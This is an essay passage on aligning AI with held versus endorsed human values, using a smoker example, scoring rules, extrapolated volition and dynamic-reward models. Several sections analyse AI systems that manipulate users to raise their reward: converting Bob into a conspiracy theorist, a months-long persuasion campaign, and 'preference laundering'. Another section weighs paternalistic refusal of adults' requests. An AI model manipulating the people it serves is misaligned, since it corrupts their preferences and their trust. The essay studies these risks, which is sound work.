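None of these methods reveals what people value and why. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used a language model to interview people about both. They define values as the criteria a person uses to make choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want it to be open and to be quiet enough for a real conversation, but only the wish for quiet reflects something they cherish.

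If a participant offers a slogan such as "Abortion is Murder", the interviewer asks about meaningful choices the participant has made and what they paid attention to when making them. It keeps asking until it can write a *values card*, which has a title, a short summary and a list of what the participant paid attention to. Two people who both say they value honesty may get different cards, because one pays attention to the limits of the evidence and the other to whether the words feel true to who they are.

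Participants then compare cards. For a given situation, they consider one value wiser than another if someone who had learned to choose by the first would no longer need the second. For example, the first might make clear what was important about the second, or balance it against something else. These comparisons form a network of cards that Klingefjord and colleagues call a *moral graph*.

They tried the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three divisive questions, including how a chatbot should reply to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt the process had represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Participants also said they had a clearer idea of what was important to them than when they started.

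A values card comes close to recording an endorsed value. The person must use the card's criterion in real choices and see paying attention to it as part of living well. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that this also makes cards harder to fake, because somebody who has never acted on a value won't know what to look for. This plausibly guards against people repeating a slogan, but it guards less against people remembering their best choices and forgetting the others.

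The interviews also deliberately leave out a good deal, including cravings that people hate. A learner with only the cards wouldn't know that the smoker craved anything or needed help. The interviewer also helps write the card. A person may approve of a well-phrased summary because it is flattering, or because it is clearer than anything they had thought before. In the second case, the interview may have created part of the value it records. The high approval rates can't distinguish these cases, because people would be pleased with the result either way.

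The cards would be more convincing if they agreed with evidence from outside the interview. Suppose a participant's card says she wants to give her children her full attention. If she also locks her phone at dinner, and still does so six months later, she is much less likely to have approved the card just because it flattered her.

### What each kind of data reveals

| Data | What it reveals about holding a value | What it reveals about endorsing it | How it misleads |
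|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, clicks and time spent | That something attracts the person, if we assume they aren't acting from mere habit | Almost nothing | The willing and unwilling addict look the same, and long sessions may give little benefit |
| A choice against an appetite | That another value was stronger on that occasion | Little by itself | Alice may eat vegetables for her health and still be glad to love ice cream |
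| Reversals and detours | That a desire gets stronger when its object is near | Some disapproval, if the person goes out of their way to avoid temptation | A false belief or a wish for variety can explain the same route |
| Return visits | Whether the attraction lasts | Little, unless we assume that people return only to what they approve of | A long addiction looks like lasting usefulness |
| Payments to cut down | How much the person wants the activity, and whether doing it strengthens the want | Little, since contented people also accept money | Lower use can look like disapproval |
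| Ratings of single items | Little by themselves, but a "no" to something that the person keeps choosing suggests a conflict | What they say they want more of, which may not be a considered view | Boredom and reluctant fascination both produce a "no" |
| Limits and other commitments | That the person expects a desire to be hard to resist | Disapproval of acting on the desire beyond some point | People who don't foresee temptation set no limit, and shame can also lead people to set one |
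| Interviews about past choices | Which criteria the person remembers using | What they stand by when they consider it | They leave out disowned desires, and the interviewer may shape the answer |

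## What an AI should optimise when the two disagree

Even if a household assistant had perfect estimates of a smoker's craving and his disapproval of it, its designer would still have to decide how the assistant should respond when the smoker asks for a pack.

### Scoring the smoker's options

Suppose the assistant has three options, each with a made-up held score and endorsed score. The held score measures how well an option satisfies what the smoker is drawn to, and the endorsed score measures how much he approves of it when he thinks about it.

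| Option | Held score | Endorsed score |
|---|---|---|
| Supply cigarettes | 10 | −6 |
| Withhold cigarettes | −4 | 3 |
| Offer a treatment that ends the craving | 0 | 8 |

An assistant that satisfies held values gives cigarettes to a smoker who wants to quit. Its designer never has to decide which of a person's desires are really their own, and this approach would work well for someone whose neighbours have made them ashamed of a harmless desire. But the assistant would bring the drug to Frankfurt's unwilling addict as readily as to the willing one.

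An assistant that satisfies only endorsed values offers the smoker the treatment. But most people approve of far more self-improvement than they would want anyone to arrange for them. If a fourth option were a running club at dawn, which the smoker thoroughly approves of but would hate, it might score −9 on his held values and 9 on his endorsed values. The assistant would enrol him in the club because its endorsed score is higher than the treatment's 8.

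Endorsed values could instead be used only to rule options out. The assistant discards every option with a negative endorsed score, then picks the remaining option with the highest held score. This rules out supplying cigarettes. Of the remaining options, the treatment has a held score of 0, compared with −4 for withholding cigarettes and −9 for the running club, so the assistant offers the treatment. If no treatment existed, it would withhold the cigarettes.

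The veto is crude for scores just below zero. It would rule out a box of chocolates with scores of 10 and −0.1, as it does the cigarettes, although the smoker barely disapproves of the chocolates. The designer could set the limit at −3 instead, but would then have to justify that number.

Weighing the two scores avoids a sharp limit. If held values get a weight of w, between 0 and 1, the three original options score as follows:

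supply: 10w − 6(1 − w) = 16w − 6

withhold: −4w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − 7w

treatment: 0w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 8w

Treatment and supply score equally when 24w = 14, so treatment is best below w ≈ 0.58 and supply is best above it. Withholding is never best, because treatment beats it on both scores. Without the treatment, withholding would be best below w ≈ 0.39 and supply above it, so at w = 0.5 an assistant that did not know about the treatment would order the cigarettes.

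The right weight is hard to determine because the two scores have no common unit. If the designer doubled the endorsement scale, cigarettes would score −12 and treatment 16, and the threshold would move to about 0.74 without any change in the smoker. The veto rule gives the same answer on either scale because it uses only the sign of the endorsed score.

Weighing also lets a strong enough craving override his disapproval. If the held score for cigarettes rises from 10 to 20, the threshold drops to about 0.41. An assistant with a weight of 0.5 would offer treatment to a moderate addict and cigarettes to a severe one, even if both men disapproved of smoking equally.

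The smoker could choose the rule himself. He might tell the assistant to refuse him cigarettes but never to interfere with his food, which sets a different weight for each subject. Armstrong's synthesis allows for such preferences. But a person's view of how to settle a conflict can change along with the conflict. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food.

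Both of Alice's instructions are about how to treat her requests. If the assistant always follows the first, she can never change her mind, but always following the latest would make the first pointless. It might help if the assistant accepted the new instruction only when she repeats it the next morning. This is sensible, but it assumes that Alice judges better in the morning, which she might dispute when she is hungry.

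### What a better-informed person would want

The smoker's scores may also be based on mistakes. If he wrongly believed that the treatment caused seizures, he might give it an endorsed score of −2, and the veto rule would exclude it. An assistant could try to work out what he would endorse if he were better informed.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Somebody who knows this doesn't help Fred by handing him box A. In a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*. *Extrapolating* it means predicting what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wished he were.

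The last condition involves endorsement. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact, Fred hates Steve, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition. The procedure would also take into account whether Fred *wants* a given desire to count, so an unwilling smoker could exclude his craving.

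Yudkowsky proposed a superintelligent AI that would act where the extrapolated wishes of humanity agree. Philosophers have similar theories about individuals. According to an *ideal-adviser theory*, what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of them would want for them as they actually are. The definition refers to the actual person because a fully informed smoker might have no craving, and so no use for treatment himself, but could still recommend it to his actual self, who does have the craving.

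Carroll and colleagues point out that the conditions in ideal-adviser theories are probably unreachable, and that one philosopher required the adviser to be omniscient. Since nobody can consult such an adviser, an AI would have to predict the adviser's verdict from the imperfect choices and remarks of real people, so its designer would again face the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

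Reflection may also lead to more than one conclusion. Suppose the smoker could spend a year thinking about his habit. If he started with medical journals, he might come to see each cigarette as a few minutes lost. If he started with memoirs by people who regretted their caution, he might decide that a shorter life with cigarettes suited him. He could end up knowing the same facts either way. Two people with different temperaments at the start could diverge even further.

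Yudkowsky recognised this. His Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and would need years of education before he could specify one. Versions of Fred that started out identical would probably write different AIs. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability *spread*, and uses *distance* for how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person today. The wish for box B is a very short distance away. His later post *What I Think, If Not Why* describes superposing the possible end points of humanity's reflection and looking for what has the most coherent support among them.

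Yudkowsky also thinks distance and spread should weaken a positive instruction much faster than a warning. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our extrapolated selves, in some unimaginably distant form, would value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand today. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the predictions become too chaotic, he thinks the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

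This is close to the veto rule, with better-informed selves holding the veto. It works best when doing nothing is safe. One of the smoker's possible selves might warn against the cigarettes and another against the treatment. An assistant that obeyed both would do nothing, and he would keep smoking the packs he buys himself.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes learning from genuine value change, in which someone takes up a new way of life or their values simply drift. After such a change, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so a rule of deferring to the better-informed self doesn't determine which to follow.

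### What the scores leave out

In the table, *offering* the treatment scores 8. If the scores covered only the result, the assistant would also score 8 for secretly putting a drug in the smoker's coffee, because that would end the craving just as well. But the smoker may approve of losing the craving without approving of anyone secretly removing it.

A designer could give the secret drug its own, much lower score, but a prediction that someone would approve, however high it scores, can't replace consent. If a patient is awake, a surgeon who is 95% sure he would agree to an operation still has to ask him, because his agreement is what makes the operation permissible.

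Treatment also changes the smoker's scores. Once the craving has gone, his held score for cigarettes might fall from 10 to 0, and withholding them would no longer bother him. He therefore gives up something worth 10 by his old scores and nothing by his new ones. His case is fairly easy because he approves of the change before it happens and is content with it later. The aesthete's case is harder because the aesthete dreaded becoming a Britney Spears fan but would also have been content later.

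### Changing the person to raise the score

An assistant that lives with the smoker for years can also affect his scores by changing his values. If its designer told it to maximise his held values, it could switch him to a more addictive brand, so that every later pack satisfied a stronger craving. If it maximised his endorsed values, it could try to change what he endorses.

Suppose the assistant counts his endorsed score each month, as he sees things that month. Treatment earns 8 a month. Alternatively, the assistant could supply cigarettes and spend the first month persuading him that smoking is part of who he is. That month earns −6, but afterwards he approves of smoking wholeheartedly and gives it 9 a month. Over n months, the totals are:

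treatment: 8n

persuasion: −6 + 9(n − 1) = 9n − 15

The two are equal at fifteen months, and persuasion scores higher from the sixteenth month onwards. Persuasion would also avoid the veto rule, since he would no longer disapprove of the cigarettes.

Something like this happens in a second version of Alice's story. During training, her assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It ignores her original request and supports her old habits. By the end she is truly satisfied and endorses what it did, although she would have been horrified by it when she made the request.

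Carroll and colleagues model such cases with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, an extension of the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning. At each step t, the world is in a state s and the person is in a *cognitive state* θ, which covers anything that affects their evaluations, including beliefs and moods. The AI takes an action a, and both states may change, with probability

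T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, Rθ, which can evaluate any step, including steps that happen when the person is in a different cognitive state. The AI's total score is then

Σ Rθ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

and the designer has to decide which θ to use at each step. If no single plan is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous*.

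The main example is Bob, who doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories. He gives a score of 10 to each step in which it leaves him alone and −100 to each step in which it shows him one. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 to each step in which he is shown another. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30, and converting him earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises the total, scoring each step by the values he holds at that step, will convert him.

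Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two cognitive states and no way back to the first. If the AI can earn a higher long-run average reward by changing the person than by leaving them unchanged, then over a long enough period its best plan is to change them.

An AI may sometimes be right to do this. Consider Diana, whose case is mathematically identical to Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. Once she is energised, she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired. Many readers will side with the energised Diana and the unconverted Bob. No rule that uses only the states, rewards and probabilities can give both answers, because these are the same in the two cases.

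### Eight ways to judge a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each has a cost.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It can pay to make the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even over one step |
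| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in views they would have outgrown, or make their later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help them to develop better than they would have alone, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | It often permits little except doing nothing |
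| Myopic reward | The person now, about the present step only | The AI is less capable, and some harmful influence pays off immediately |
| Privileged reward | One evaluation that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every evaluation the person could come to have | Often only inaction passes |

An AI that optimises a person's initial reward gains nothing by changing their later evaluations, because it never consults them. This offers some protection against persuasion, but it can also hold the person to an ambition that makes them unhappy. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he was. A smoker who thought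 at eighteen that cigarettes were glamorous would have a similar problem at fifty if the AI still served that view.

Planning over a shorter period removes the incentive for slow campaigns such as the sixteen-month one, but can make quick tricks more attractive. For example, clickbait raises engagement immediately and reduces users' trust in the website later, so an AI that plans only one step ahead would ignore the loss of trust.

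The table lists extrapolated volition as a privileged reward. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with it if the designer has chosen the reward well, but they doubt that designers can do so in complex settings.

ParetoUD is their own attempt to avoid the choice. A plan π must do at least as well as inaction according to every cognitive state the person could reach:

EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(inaction), for every θ

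Here EU is the expected total reward. Among the plans that pass the test, the AI picks one that it can't improve for any θ without making it worse for another. For the smoker, the test can be stricter than it looks. If the assistant *could* turn him into a contented smoker who would object to the treatment, that objection makes the treatment fail, even though nobody wants the conversion and it may never happen.

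Carroll and colleagues' examples are tiny, and they assume that the AI already knows every reward function. This assumption strengthens their point, because the difficulty remains even when the AI has nothing left to learn about the reward functions. However, the framework doesn't represent endorsement separately, because each reward function combines everything that affects an evaluation, including cravings and considered judgements, into one number. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people evaluate *transitions* between reward functions. The smoker could then approve of losing the craving and disapprove of learning to love it. The designer would still have to decide whether to ask him before or after he changed.

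### Limits on influence

Later work mostly tries to separate acceptable influence from the rest. Kanwal and Tran consider ParetoUD too conservative for real use, and propose to limit how far and how fast an AI may shift someone's preferences. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the preferences we expect the person to have at time t with the AI and with some baseline, such as minimal intervention. They require

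Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

where B is a total budget and δ is a speed limit. This would catch a recommender system that remade someone's tastes in a weekend. But a distance has no direction. If the treatment cuts the smoker's short-term wish to smoke from 90% of occasions to 10%, and persuasion raises his idea of himself as a smoker from 10% to 90%, each moves one layer of his preferences by 80 points. A budget that blocked one would block the other. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction, where an AI may have to intervene to preserve a person's agency.

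Other proposals focus on how a system influences people. According to *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a robot that adapts to its users may influence them ethically if it helps them towards their own goals, does so openly, and lets them refuse with a proper understanding of what they are refusing. Offering the treatment meets these conditions, but drugging the coffee doesn't. The persuasion campaign is harder to classify once it has succeeded, because smoking has become one of the user's own goals. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls a related danger "preference laundering", in which a system's objectives gradually become the user's preferences, so the system appears to serve them. To detect this, an auditor would need a record of what the user wanted before the system began influencing them.

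*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes in moral preferences, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. It concludes that alignment requires understanding what caused the change. This is reasonable, but knowing the cause isn't enough to tell whether a change is legitimate, since a good argument and a clever sales pitch can both change someone's mind through conversation.

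### The charge of paternalism

An assistant that refuses to order cigarettes for an adult who asks for them could be accused of *paternalism*, which means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. Diana may thank her trainer once she feels energised, but when she was tired she had asked it to leave her alone. Yudkowsky, who proposed that an AI should extrapolate what people want, writes in *What I Think, If Not Why* that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf.

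The usual reply is that the standard comes from the person. If a smoker asks a friend to hide his cigarettes and later begs for them, a friend who refuses is enforcing the smoker's own judgement. An AI that acts on endorsed values would likewise be enforcing the judgement of the person it serves.

That is a good reply when the smoker did ask. It is much weaker when the assistant has inferred his disapproval from a locked phone and a few remarks, because if the inference is wrong, the assistant is imposing a view he never held. His protest is also evidence that the inference is wrong. Yudkowsky thinks that people should extrapolate a friend's wishes only as far as the friend would readily agree, because people predict badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his answer.

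When a smoker asks for a pack of cigarettes, an assistant can remind him of what he said last week and then respect his answer. Yudkowsky doesn't extend this rule to a genie. He thinks a genie that warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it would be little better than a murderer. The difference seems to be how much harm a single request can do. An assistant has more reason to refuse when the person can't undo the result.

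It also matters whether the assistant declines to help or gets in the way. A smoker whose assistant won't order cigarettes can still walk to the shop. If the assistant also controlled his bank account and front door, its refusal would amount to a ban. Supplying the cigarettes isn't neutral either, since each pack may strengthen the craving that prompts the next request.

### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences are the wrong target, and that designers should align each AI system with norms suited to its role. For a general-purpose assistant, the target would be the ideal of a good assistant, which doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone values. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It recognises that someone's values can take priority over their immediate requests,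 and it lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might refuse to help someone harm them directly.

Part of this is already common practice. The people who rate a chatbot's answers during training usually judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would want those answers for themselves. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes from this that the ratings are evidence about a standard, which is the real target.

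An AI's role could explain why the same scores should lead to different actions. A supermarket's ordering tool can add the cigarettes to the basket, because shoppers don't expect it to ask about their ideals. A coaching app that the smoker installed to help him quit should argue with him. A general assistant might remind him once that he plans to quit, offer the treatment, and then do as he says.

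The approach still needs the distinction between held and endorsed values, because an assistant can't give a person's values priority over a request without telling the two apart. The approach also shifts part of the problem to whoever writes the norms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that everyone with a stake in a system negotiate and agree on them. But a society that condemned homosexuality might agree that a good assistant should discourage it, and a gay user would then face his neighbours' disapproval from his own assistant.

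Even respectable roles can conflict. Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that nurses may learn to focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while physicians may concentrate on diagnosis and treatment. Combining their preferences could hide this difference. Li also warns that if communities must work out the norms themselves, the quality of alignment may depend on whether they have the means to do so.

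### Relieving pain or abolishing the dislike of it

The rules also disagree about the patient who wants to be rid of her pain but wants to face her illness with her ordinary reactions intact. Suppose a painkiller would remove 25 of her 30 units of suffering, and a second drug would remove all 30 by permanently stopping her from minding pain. The painkiller has a held score of 25 and an endorsed score of 5, while the second drug has a held score of 30 and an endorsed score of −10.

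An assistant that satisfies held values chooses the drug that stops her minding pain, because the drug scores 30 and the painkiller scores 25. If both removed all her suffering, it would have no reason to prefer either. An assistant that follows the endorsed-values rule or the veto rule chooses the painkiller, as does one that weighs the scores and puts a weight below 0.75 on held values. For a patient who would be glad to stop minding pain, the drug's endorsed score would be positive, and the veto rule would select it.

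The cook who approves of disliking pain only because it protects her skin is a different case. Under the veto rule, the assistant respects her present approval and leaves the dislike alone. If it instead follows what she would endorse with better information, it might tell her about a reliable burn alarm and find that she no longer minds losing the dislike.

An AI that counted only final satisfaction would have a further reason to remove a patient's dislike of pain, because doing so might also remove her complaints. People with pain asymbolia are unconcerned by their pain, which suggests that asking the patient afterwards might not reveal that she had once refused. A medical assistant that followed a good doctor's norms would ask first. It would relieve her pain when she requested it, but it would not stop her minding pain unless she had specifically agreed to that.
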